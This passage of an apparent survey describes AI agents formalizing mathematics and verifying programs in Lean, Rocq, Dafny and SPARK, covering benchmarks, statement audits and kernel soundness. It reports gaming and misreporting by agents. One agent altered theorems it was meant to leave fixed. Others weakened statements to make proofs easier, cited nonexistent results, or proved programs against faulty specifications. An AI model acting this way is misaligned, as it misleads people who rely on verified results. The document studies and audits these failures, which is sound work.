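The costs are not comparable, because the first estimates what the computing would cost at metered prices, while the second is the price of two monthly subscriptions, which may not cover what the provider spends. The books and working methods also differed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that every such comparison mixes the effect of a newer model with that of their harness, and they leave changing only the harness while keeping the model fixed to future work. Still, the figures show that by the summer of 2026 a few people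 with ordinary subscriptions could complete a project of this size. In a similar small trial, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalize, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Vinogradov's theorem, Fermat's theorem and the results in textbooks all have published proofs. Agents working from a known proof know that the theorem is true and roughly which lemmas they will need, so when they get stuck they can suspect their own version of a lemma before they doubt the whole plan. Basis's agents could draw on proofs about compilers for other languages, but those proofs do not show how a heap of JavaScript objects should correspond to WebAssembly's memory.

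Agents do not always need a known proof, since they had only tests to start from when they wrote the library proofs. But those theorems all have the same simple form, and proving that a program never crashes may take a lot of work without requiring many new ideas. Anthropic also reports that Claude has formalized many of its own recent mathematical results while still working out the proofs. It uses partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it might run a numerical simulation.

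## Benchmarks and comparisons of agent designs

Comparing projects as different as Basis's compiler and the Fermat proof can't show whether the model, the harness or the task mattered most. Benchmarks are meant to settle such questions by giving every system the same problems and budget, allowing no human help, and counting failures as well as successes. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat Terence Tao's complaint that announcements of AI proofs seldom mention failed attempts and often omit the cost and the amount of human guidance.

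Nearly all proving benchmarks also supply the formal statement. Lean can check a proof without anyone reading it, but it has no reference to check a new statement against. When the statement is fixed, a tool like comparator can confirm that the submission proves exactly that statement, so scoring is easy and hard to dispute. However, these benchmarks leave out the work on definitions and statements, where people have stayed involved longest. For example, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two agents that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and another that solved 11. These scores are good evidence of how well the agents choose proof strategies and write proof scripts, but the agents did not have to write the formal statements themselves.

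### A benchmark that tests specifications

CLEVER is one of the few exceptions. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, took 161 exercises from HumanEval, a well-known set of small Python programming problems, and wrote a Lean specification for each by hand. This took about 25 minutes per exercise, plus 15 minutes of review. The system being tested gets the exercise in English and has to produce four things:

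1. a formal specification, written without seeing the reference specification;
2. a proof that its specification is equivalent to the reference;
3. a program;
4. a proof that the program meets the reference.

In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one exercise, which was to add two integers. Slightly simplified, the two specifications and the theorem connecting them were:

```lean
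-- the reference, written by a person
def problem_spec (f : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  f x y - x - y = 0

-- the specification the model wrote
def generated_spec (f : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  f x y = x + y

theorem equivalent (f : Int → Int → Int) :
    (∀ x y, problem_spec f x y) ↔ (∀ x y, generated_spec f x y)
```

The theorem is that any program `f` meets the model's specification exactly when it meets the reference specification. The reference uses subtraction so that a model can't copy the program out of it. If the model's specification required only that swapping `x` and `y` leaves the result unchanged, a program that always returns 0 would meet it but not the reference. The theorem would then be false, and the model would get no credit. Equivalence scoring can therefore catch the kind of weak specification that Swamy had to find by reading.

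The systems in that evaluation ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 and had 600 seconds per exercise. At best, they proved three specifications equivalent to the reference and 14 programs correct.

### Faults in half of the references

A year later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used the same 161 exercises to test three coding agents: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The agents could search Mathlib and see Lean's goals, and had an hour for each task (four for Kimi, which ran more slowly). They could also report a task as impossible, with an argument or a counterexample. Kimi often altered text it was supposed to leave unchanged, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem, so the harness had to restore the original.

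Under CLEVER's own criterion, Claude did best, solving 59 of the 161 exercises. Errors in the benchmark caused many of its failures. From the agents' reports, Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

One of the 80 is an example that Thakur and colleagues had used to show what a good specification looks like. The program should return true exactly when a list `q` is a palindrome and its sum is at most `w`. The reference requires this of the result:

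```lean
(result → List.Palindrome q) ∧
(result → List.sum q ≤ w) ∧
(¬ List.Palindrome q → ¬ result) ∧
(¬ (List.sum q ≤ w) → ¬ result)
```

The last two lines only restate the first two, and no line requires the result ever to be true, so a program that always returns false would meet the specification. People had written, reviewed and published this specification as an illustration.

In 48 of the 80 cases, the fault was a mistake in using Lean. The most common was writing "and" where the specification needed "if … then". One reference requires that the modulus is positive *and* that the result is right, so no program can meet it when the modulus is zero. Missing brackets accounted for another 12. Other references were based on a misreading of the exercise, including one that describes decryption instead of encryption and one that requires the smallest prime instead of the largest.

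Four exercises were impossible for reasons outside the reference specification. Two of these depended on unsolved problems in number theory, including the Collatz conjecture.

For 13 exercises, Claude's specifications never matched a sound reference specification because the English description was ambiguous. In one exercise, which was to find a root of a polynomial, the reference accepts an approximate root, which the description never mentions, while Claude's specifications required an exact one. In others, Claude's specifications and the reference differed on whether the output list had to keep the order of the input.

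Better instructions did little to help the agents guess the reference's reading of an exercise. With more guidance and some examples, Claude wrote valid specifications for 157 exercises instead of 147, but the number equivalent to the reference fell from 59 to 56. Sosso and colleagues then asked it for every reasonable reading of the 105 exercises it had not matched in the guided run. Of the 290 specifications it wrote, 15 matched the reference, covering 11 exercises.

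*VERINA* (2025), which introduced a rival benchmark, had already objected that CLEVER's scoring relies on a sound and complete reference. Another weakness is that the theorem holds for any two specifications that no program can meet, however different they are, because both sides of the `↔` are false for every program. Claude proved two such equivalences.

### How the CLEVER figures fit together

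Published success rates for Claude on CLEVER range from 37% to 99% because they measure different things. The table counts an exercise as solved if Claude succeeded in at least one run.

| What Claude achieved | Exercises | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a valid specification | 159 | 161 | 98.8% |
| Proved its specification equivalent to the reference | 67 | 161 | 41.6% |
| The same, counting only sound references | 65 | 80 | 81.3% |
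| Proved a program correct against the reference | 104 | 161 | 64.6% |
| The same, counting only sound references | 70 | 80 | 87.5% |
| Did both (CLEVER's criterion) | 59 | 161 | 36.6% |
| Proved a program correct against its own specification | 154 | 157 | 98.1% |
| The same, where its own specification was also valid | 151 | 157 | 96.2% |

The 87.5% and 98.1% come from *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, an earlier abstract about the same work, and the counts beside them match these percentages. The later paper gives 89.7% and 96.2%. It drops two impossible exercises from the 80 and seems to have started requiring a valid specification for end-to-end success. GPT-5.4 proved programs correct in 92.3% of the remaining 78 exercises, slightly more than Claude.

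The 59 is the most strictly checked of these results, since Lean verified both halves. It understates what Claude could do, because Claude usually had to repeat a faulty reference's mistake to match it. The 98.8% is much less certain, because "valid" means that the agent compared its specification with the reference and judged its own to be a fair reading of the English. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work, but the CLEVER team confirmed only the faults in the references, not the quality of Claude's replacements.

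There is strong evidence that the faults are real. Claude's results exposed a faulty helper function in addition to the 80 faulty references, bringing the total to 81 flawed exercises. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose reports did not count towards that total, between them described the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81. GPT-5.1, whose training cutoff was before CLEVER's release, found seven of the nine flawed exercises in a small sample and flagged no sound ones.

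The rise from 1 to 59 reflects better tools and much more time as well as better models. Still, it shows that by 2026 agents could write most of the scripts for short verified programs.

When Claude tried to prove programs correct against the audit's 81 flawed reference specifications, it noticed the fault in 44 cases but proved a program correct in 34 others. A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so a prover has no reason to stop. The agents found most of the faults by comparing the reference with a specification they had written independently.

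### A simple loop against a more elaborate agent

Open problems avoid one weakness of exercises like CLEVER's, whose solutions may be in a model's training data. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tried an agent on 353 Lean statements of open problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It resolved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which another agent had translated into Lean.

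The basic version of their agent is the usual loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a proof, reads Lean's errors and tries again. If it runs out of turns, it leaves notes in the file for the next attempt. The full version adds two things:

- AlphaProof, a specialised proving system, which attempts individual lemmas and can also prove that a lemma is false;
- a shared pool of partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by plausibility, clarity and novelty so that promising ones get more attempts.

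Tsoukalas and colleagues used the full version of their agent for the whole search, then ran simpler versions on the nine problems it had solved. The basic agent solved all nine. The full agent cost between a half and a fifth as much as the basic one on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others. This comparison favours the full agent because it leaves out any problem that only the basic agent could have solved. The choice of model mattered more than the design of the agent: with smaller Gemini models, the basic agent solved none of the nine. AlphaProof by itself also solved none.

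One of the nine, Erdős problem 125, shows how the agent decomposes a proof. The problem concerns two sets, the numbers whose base-3 digits are only 0 and 1 and the numbers whose base-4 digits are only 0 and 1. It asks whether the sums of one number from each set fill at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. The agent planned a proof that the answer was no, using several lemmas. AlphaProof proved all but one, which contained most of the difficulty. The agent called this lemma "too monolithic" and split it. One new lemma stated that some power of 3 lies close to some power of 4, and another stated that the sums leave gaps at those sizes. AlphaProof then completed the proof.

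On problems the agent failed to solve, decomposition often went wrong. The best partial proofs tended to put the whole difficulty into one lemma, which restated the original theorem in slightly different words and was left unproved with a `sorry`. Telling the agent not to do this didn't stop it. Other partial proofs relied on "known results" from the literature that didn't exist. Lean would not accept either kind as a finished proof, but someone who measured progress by the number of lemmas proved could be badly misled.

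Even with the statements supplied, people had to decide what some of the results meant. The agent's first proof for problem 125 used a different notion of density from the intended one, and experts had to correct the statement before the agent solved it again. Adamczewski and Bloom later reviewed the nine results, which cover seven numbered problems. They consider four of the problems unambiguously resolved. A fifth counts as solved under one interpretation of "density", and two remain open because the agent had proved only some parts or a variant.

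### The same conjectures with newer models

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested a much plainer agent on the 492 OEIS conjectures. The agent had a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed how much time and money remained, and it could resolve a conjecture by proving either it or its negation. With Claude Opus 4.8 and a limit of $50 per conjecture, it resolved 147, compared with 44 for the elaborate agent. Both agents cost about $10 per success on average.

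This comparison isn't a fair test of the two designs, because Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the model in the elaborate agent. Some of the Lean statements may also be wrong, and wrong statements are often easier to settle. Tsoukalas and colleagues had people review all 44 of their results, while Adamczewski used the statements as they were.

Adamczewski made a better comparison on a random subset of 100 conjectures, keeping the models the same and changing the agent. One version could delegate to sub-agents, keep a to-do list and store notes. Another could search 476,000 mathematics papers. Neither solved more conjectures than the plain loop, but each tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points to the success rate.

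Prove2Me's developers had left this kind of fixed-model comparison for future work. The comparison doesn't contradict their experience, because each OEIS conjecture is a single theorem that one agent can work on alone, without keeping track of thousands of linked statements like those in the Fermat project.

Most OEIS conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore built a benchmark from 68 Lean statements of Erdős problems that specialists consider important and that were open in August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them, and four other models resolved none. Repeated attempts and larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at an overall cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, has since listed 17 of the problems as solved,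 with or without AI, so the early scores are already a poor guide to which problems are out of reach.

### Dividing the work among sub-agents

*Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 2* describes a design that fixes the division of labour in advance. Six sub-agents share the mathematical work of splitting the theorem into lemmas, looking for counterexamples, proving each lemma separately, building whatever the library lacks and assembling the result. A program with no language model decides which sub-agent runs next and passes on error messages unchanged. The pipeline solved 30 of 34 challenges in theoretical computer science without human help, all stated in Lean.

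The system earned 600 of 1,000 points. The challenges it solved were worth 20 points each on average, and the four it missed were worth about 100 each, so it left the hardest ones unsolved. The result also doesn't show how much the six roles contributed, because the same model in a plain loop without those roles might have scored as well.

### Seeing the proof state

All of these agents can see how Lean responds to their attempts. In a preliminary experiment, Sosso and colleagues supplied both the program and the specification and asked only for the proof. On 32 sound CLEVER exercises, an agent built on Claude Code solved all of them, Claude Code with a simpler set of tools solved 31, and Kimina-Prover, a model trained to write Lean proofs, solved seven. Kimina-Prover had to write each proof in one go, without seeing any errors, but it was also a different model, so the lack of feedback may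 not explain the whole gap.

Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, compared two kinds of feedback using the same model. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 30 minutes to write and verify an interpreter for 47 RISC-V instructions in Rocq, and another 30 minutes to do the same in Dafny. The agent finished the Rocq version in 1,859 lines, but wrote 2,070 lines of Dafny without completing the verification.

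Fang and Xiong attribute the difference to the feedback the agent got when a proof failed. Rocq displayed the goal that was still open, which showed what the agent needed to fix. Dafny passes its proofs to an automatic solver, which gave no useful reason when it ran out of time. The agent then tried one reformulation after another, and each timed out.

This explanation is plausible and fits the improvement Galois noticed after letting its agent inspect Lean's proof state directly. But there was only one run in each language, and a second pair might have gone differently. The agent also wrote its own specifications, so it may have had harder things to prove in one run than in the other.

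The Rocq run is also impressive because the agent divided the work into separate functions and chose what to prove about each, such as that the address after a certain jump is always even. Nobody reviewed these choices during the run. The finished interpreter passed 265 tests and ran through 12 hours of fuzzing without crashing, but a model also wrote the tests, so the interpreter and the tests could share the same mistake.

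### Long projects and changing definitions

Most of these tests involve one theorem or one short function. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), agents formalize whole research papers. They proved all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, in about 27,000 lines of Lean with no unproved steps. The task was large enough to test decomposition properly, since the agents had to prove about 300 separate statements and fit them together. However, they received the target statements in a separate file.

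Adamczewski lets every agent prove a conjecture false. This tests one part of diagnosis, because the agent has to consider that the statement may be wrong instead of endlessly repairing its script. But the benchmark's statement never changes, so an agent that finds a disproof is finished. In a real project, the harder work often starts after the disproof. When the System Capless agent found that `step_masked` was false, someone had to decide whether to change the theorem or the rules of the language. Basis's agents likewise had to rework their definition of matching heaps. None of these benchmarks measures how well an agent recovers when given a half-finished development that contains a bad definition.

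CLEVER tests whether an agent can work out what someone meant, but only from a few sentences about a small function, and the agent can't ask questions. Swamy corrected the specification of Dijkstra's algorithm about a dozen times, and the agent learned more about what he wanted from each correction. A benchmark could include that kind of exchange only if it also supplied a person, or a convincing substitute, who knew what was wanted. Sosso and colleagues suggest using a model to find the ambiguities in each description and settle them before any agent is scored. That would make the scores fairer, but the benchmark would no longer test whether an agent notices that a request is ambiguous.

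## Audits of what the checked theorems say and of the checker

People wrote and reviewed CLEVER's reference specifications one at a time, and half of them were still wrong. AI systems now produce formal statements much faster than that. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard explained how to interpret such code in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He suggests four questions to ask about any Lean repository, particularly an AI-written one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four, which amount to this:

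1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard saw no reason to expect OpenAI's code to fail these tests, but for many of the papers nobody had yet run all the tests.

Answering the second question takes only a computer, though sometimes a large one. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files, and soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he saw the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

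Software can also do most of the work of answering the third and fourth questions, but answering the first requires someone who knows which theorem the author intended.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a plausible mistake. With different names, it looks like this:

```lean
def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
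```

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements, so this code defines a statement without proving it. The code compiles even though the statement is false: Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The theorem that Anthropic's agents proved avoids this by assuming that all three numbers are greater than 0.

The mistake is harmless if somebody attempts a proof, because they will fail. A bad correction could do more damage. Suppose someone removed the problem with 0 by assuming that `z < x`. The theorem would then be true and take only a few lines to prove, since xᵏ alone would be bigger than zᵏ, but it would be unrelated to Fermat's Last Theorem.

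So a proof protects people from statements that are too strong, but not from ones that are too weak. All the faulty specifications that Swamy's agents proved for Dijkstra's algorithm were too weak, as was CLEVER's palindrome example.

When nobody attempts the proof, even a statement that is too strong can go unnoticed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains Lean versions of the main theorems in papers from a leading journal, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. A false statement like Buzzard's could stay in such a collection for years. The project therefore gave an AI system each paper with its Lean file and told it to look for subtle errors in the statement and its underlying definitions, but not to attempt the proof, which would have been a major project in itself.

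### Papers that don't match their code

In around 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252 papers, or 35% of the whole release, whose main theorem may have a Lean proof. (Buzzard also puts the share of papers with Lean code at around 45%, which would be 325 papers. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites OpenAI's own figure of roughly 42%, but that is a share of the top-line results.)

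One of the 38 papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture itself. Buzzard considers this impressive in itself. He points out that OpenAI never claimed the code proved the conjecture, and it seems to him that OpenAI published the collection before some of the formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who knows only that a paper comes with checked Lean code could easily assume that the code covers the main result.

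*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool for finding such gaps. Given a theorem in a paper, LeanTrail uses a fixed procedure to shortlist Lean statements that might correspond to it, and a language model judges whether any of them matches. An ordinary program then searches everything the statement's proof depends on for `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. The model isn't given the result of this second check, so it can't treat a finished proof as evidence that the statement matches. For Lech's conjecture, Corollary 5.4 could pass the second check, but the paper's main theorem should fail the first.

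*MechAlign* (2026) reports a review of 201 theorems from 173 of OpenAI's projects, in which reviewers compared each Lean statement with its description in the code's comments. It also sets out a comparison of three ways to do this, in which the reviewer sees only the statement, searches the whole project, or gets a graph of the definitions behind the statement. Seeing only the statement is clearly not enough. In the toy compiler from the first section, someone who saw only `compile_preserves` could not tell whether `value` was 0 for every expression.

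However, nobody had independently checked the comments against the papers. If a comment accurately described Corollary 5.4 and the Lean code accurately stated it, a reviewer would find no mismatch, even though the paper's main theorem was missing. For this reason, *MechAlign* treats any findings about the papers themselves as provisional.

A paper's author is usually the person best placed to compare it with its Lean version, but may not know Lean. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a system for such authors that lists each assumption of a Lean theorem next to the phrase in the paper that it formalizes, so they can confirm the assumptions one at a time. It also marks assumptions that have no counterpart in the text, where an agent might have made the theorem easier to prove. In the example shown, the author can check the assumptions without reading the proofs in a development of about 26,000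 lines.

Sometimes the paper turns out to be wrong. The same team ran the system on its own paper about neural causal models, and the system proved 20 of the 29 results and refuted two. Those two could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

### When only the argument differs

A Lean statement can match the paper's theorem while the Lean proof follows a different argument. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid, and published a Lean proof with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory*, one of their examples is an estimate that needs four additional derivatives in the written proof and five in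 Lean. The Lean version seems weaker because it requires a smoother function.

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization. The first is to find any proof that Lean will accept for a statement already written correctly in Lean. The second is to translate a whole text faithfully, including its arguments. An agent that succeeds at the first task has shown that the theorem is true, but the written proof may still contain a mistake that the agent avoided or repaired. The objection about derivatives is of this kind. It means that the paper's own version of the estimate lacks a Lean proof, but it gives no reason to doubt a correctly stated theorem.

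They also prove that ambiguities in ordinary mathematical language make faithful translation harder, in a precise sense, than the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem in every case, so none can always translate faithfully. But this result concerns every possible text. Many programs obviously stop, and many theorems have only one sensible reading, so the result doesn't predict how often agents will mistranslate ordinary papers. The examples are better evidence about that, although there are too few to give a rate.

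### How much a person has to read

The Fermat proof has 13.4 million lines by Buzzard's count, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, but someone who wants to know what it proves needs to read only one of them. Other projects require much more reading:

| Project | Lines to read | Lines of code | Share to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1 | 13.4 million | 1 in 13.4 million |
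| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 | Over 250,000 | About 1 in 45 |
| Hodge conjecture, statement only | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 | Possibly all |
| Rinard's Axon compiler | About 700 | 38,188 | About 1 in 55 |
| Swamy's textbook algorithms | About 5,000 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 20 |

The second and third rows come from Buzzard's Xena Project post. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library, and about 5,600 of these contain the definitions that matter. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. This figure may include helper lemmas that a reader could skip, so it isn't strictly comparable with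 the 5,600.

At a line a minute, an arbitrary but not especially slow pace for unfamiliar definitions, reading the 5,600 lines would take 93 hours, or a little over two working weeks. The 10,000 lines for the Hodge conjecture would take just over four weeks. Reading all 250,000 lines behind the classification would take more than two years, and reading the whole Fermat proof about 124 years. Skipping the proofs therefore greatly reduces the reading, but two weeks is still a lot to ask of someone who understands the groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

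These figures follow the definitions in the statement, and the length of the proof hardly affects them. To find out what a theorem means, a reader starts with its statement, looks up each definition it mentions, then looks up the definitions those mention, and stops on reaching a library they trust. The toy compiler needs only two rounds:

```text
compile_preserves
  the statement mentions         Expr, compile, run, value
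  those definitions mention      Instr, step
  the proof also uses            run_append   (no need to read)
```

The six definitions take up 19 lines and the statement takes up two, so a reader has 21 lines to read, however long the proof of `run_append` is. But if the machine had 500 instructions instead of two, `Instr` and `step` would grow by hundreds of lines, and the reader would need to read all of them to know what "running the program" meant.

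*Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that automatically sorts these links into eight kinds, based on whether the link starts at a theorem or a definition, whether it occurs in the type or the value, and whether it leads to a theorem or a definition. A theorem's type is its statement and its value is its proof, so a reader can ignore everything that appears only in the value. The reader can't do this for a definition, because its value gives it its meaning. For instance, `step` appears only in the value of `run`, but changing it would change what `compile_preserves` means. The tool leaves out Mathlib and Lean's standard library, and reviewers can record how confident they are in each item, so a team can divide up the reading.

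Leaving out Mathlib is reasonable only because people have already reviewed it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors. Because of their work, a reader of Fermat's Last Theorem needs to check only one line. Most of the sporadic groups are still missing from Mathlib. If experts reviewed good definitions of them and added these to the library, the next reader of the classification would have far fewer than 5,600 lines to check, and the proof wouldn't have to change.

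A short statement can still mislead, because `+` stands for whichever addition Lean finds for the type, and a project can supply its own addition or introduce new notation. Lean's reference manual recommends looking closely at both when in doubt, and mentions that some external checkers can display a statement without the project's own notation.

### Using the proof to test the statement

According to Buzzard, by far the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that its system proved it. This is a sensible argument for some kinds of mistake, even though it sounds circular. In its usual form, the theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false, and nobody could have proved it.

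The argument doesn't work for a list that is too long, because if one family were defined so loosely that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and easy to prove. A reader can therefore concentrate on whether any definitions are too broad, and worry less about whether anything is missing.

Another way to test a definition is to prove some of its consequences. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* mentions a measure called BPF, which uses the consequences of a formal statement to assess whether it matches the informal one. M₁₁, the smallest sporadic group, is the only simple group with 7,920 elements. If agents proved that the group they had defined was simple and had 7,920 elements, a reader could accept the definition without following its construction. The reader would still need to understand the definitions of "simple" and "group", but Mathlib already has those. This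 is harder to do for a compiler, because no single number identifies the correct meaning of a programming language.

### Weak theorems in a numerical analysis textbook

Agents can weaken statements throughout a project, not only in invented examples like `z < x`. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations. Mathlib barely covers this subject, so the agent had to build much of the theory from scratch, including definitions that a project in a better-covered field could have imported.

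Meek and colleagues then used language models to judge three things: whether the Lean statements meant the same as the textbook's, whether the code reused what Mathlib already had, and whether its files reused one another's results. They applied the same tests to the published output of two other systems, RepoProver and M2F. The kernel had accepted the code, but three kinds of mismatch kept recurring:

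- Some Lean theorems covered only part of a theorem that had several parts.
- Some had extra assumptions, which made them weaker than the originals.
- Some restricted a parameter that the textbook left general.

For example, a textbook theorem about methods of every order might become a Lean theorem about methods of order two. The narrower theorem is true, so proving it does not reveal the change. All three patterns make a theorem easier to prove, and the kernel does not detect that kind of change. Paraskevopoulou's agent also made its theorem easier to prove when it dropped a bound from the statement.

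Meek and colleagues conclude that the quality of a formalization is substantially lower than the number of theorems that compile would suggest. They are probably right, since they found the same problems in the output of three systems. But their judges were also language models and could have missed weak statements or objected to sound ones, so their method is better for finding theorems a person should look at than for certifying the rest.

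### Defects in verified security software

Software leaves more room for such gaps, because people often verify only some of what a program should do. The agent-written security software in Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* includes cryptography, a client for the messaging system Matrix, and TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. It uses SPARK, a more automatic verifier than Lean. As *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (2025) explains, the programmer adds conditions that should hold before and after each function runs. GNATprove turns the code and these conditions into logical formulas, known as proof obligations, and automatic provers try to prove them. GNATprove also generates obligations for common errors, such as division by zero and reading past the end of an array, even without a written specification.

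GNATprove proved 49,280 proof obligations for Philipp's software. These proofs establish that selected cryptographic functions compute the right results and that the rest of the code is free of run-time errors. He estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand.

Even so, some defects got past the prover. Known-answer tests (which compare the program's output with published results), interoperability tests (in which the software communicates with someone else's implementation), and human review of the specifications helped to find and fix them.

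Suppose an encryption function used one wrong constant but never divided by zero or read outside an array. If it had no further specification, GNATprove could prove every obligation. But nobody else's software could decrypt the result, and comparing the output with a single published example would reveal the error. Such an example is independent of the agent, unlike tests the agent wrote itself.

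The number of obligations is therefore a poor measure of how well the software works. A function that handles many arrays can generate dozens of obligations, none of them about its purpose. Philipp's main conclusion is that an agent's work is only as trustworthy as the feedback the agent gets.

### Checking that the proof is complete

Buzzard's third question is easier to answer mechanically. Lean's manual recommends a series of checks, each of which rules out more than the one before:

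| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue double check mark | Finds missing steps in the theorem's own proof |
| `#print axioms` | Finds holes and extra axioms in everything the theorem depends on |
| `lean4checker` | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that skipped it the first time |
| comparator | Compares the statement with a trusted copy, builds the project in a sandbox and can use several kernels |

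Lean's three standard axioms are `propext`, which makes two statements equal if each implies the other; `Quot.sound`, which makes related objects equal when mathematicians group them together; and `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any nonempty collection. Most mathematicians use all three without thinking about them.

The axiom report also shows when a proof relies on compiled code. Some tactics have Lean run compiled code and accept the answer, since this can be much faster than having the kernel do the calculation. Anyone relying on the proof must then trust the compiler too. Since version 4.29, Lean has recorded each such calculation as a separate axiom with `_native` in its name. External checkers can't confirm these calculations because they have no access to the compiler, so a project that needs the strictest checks has to avoid these tactics.

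To use comparator, someone first writes a challenge file containing the theorem's statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The agent submits a separate file with the same theorem and its proof. The two statements have to match in every definition they use, and the kernels run outside the sandbox, where code in the submission can't reach them.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the challenge could be Mathlib's own statement. The Next Web reports that comparator confirmed that the proved theorem matches that statement and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. For the classification, the same tool would need a challenge file that contained or imported the 5,600 lines of definitions. It could then detect any change to the definitions, but it couldn't check whether they were correct. Somebody therefore still has to read the statement once, but comparator removes the need to reread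 it after every change.

Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating in the Fermat proof. He asked an agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and it returned about 100 of the 13.4 million lines, few enough for a person to read in an afternoon. This search relies on the agent having missed nothing, but comparator's sandbox and the other kernels provide a separate check that doesn't depend on the agent.

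### Whether to trust the kernel

All of these checks rely on at least one kernel being right. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes how an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's official kernel and an out-of-date independent checker in late July 2026 because each had a bug. Lean's developers fixed theirs within an hour of it being reported.

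Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the incident as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Lean stores complete proof terms so that other programs can check them. He objects that these terms take up a lot of memory and that the backup checkers can fail too. He prefers an older design in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel can create theorems, so the proof terms don't need to be kept. He also says that Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own.

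Two days later, evidence emerged against the broader part of his argument. OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in security, and the system had found several more programming mistakes. De Moura reports that nanoda, the main independent checker, caught all of them. So a second checker does catch errors that the first one misses, provided people keep it up to date.

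The protection each extra checker provides is hard to estimate. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both accept only one in a million. But programs with similar designs tend to make similar mistakes, and one of the other checkers, lean4lean, follows the official kernel very closely. Someone who searches for a proof that fools both checkers is also much more likely to succeed than someone who submits bad proofs at random.

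In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says the risk of agents deliberately exploiting bugs in Lean is theoretical so far, and he has not seen one try unless someone asked it to. Auditors, however, have found dozens of papers and many textbook theorems whose Lean statements don't match the originals. Some exploits may have gone unnoticed, but on present evidence a reader with limited time should spend it checking that the Lean statement matches the original.

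### Checkers with proofs of their own

Breitner nevertheless wanted a checker that could not accept a false theorem. He began his first design with Claude on 30 July. As it checked a proof, it justified each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Each accepted proof would come with its own justification, so people would not have had to trust the checker in general. This checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and he gave it up.

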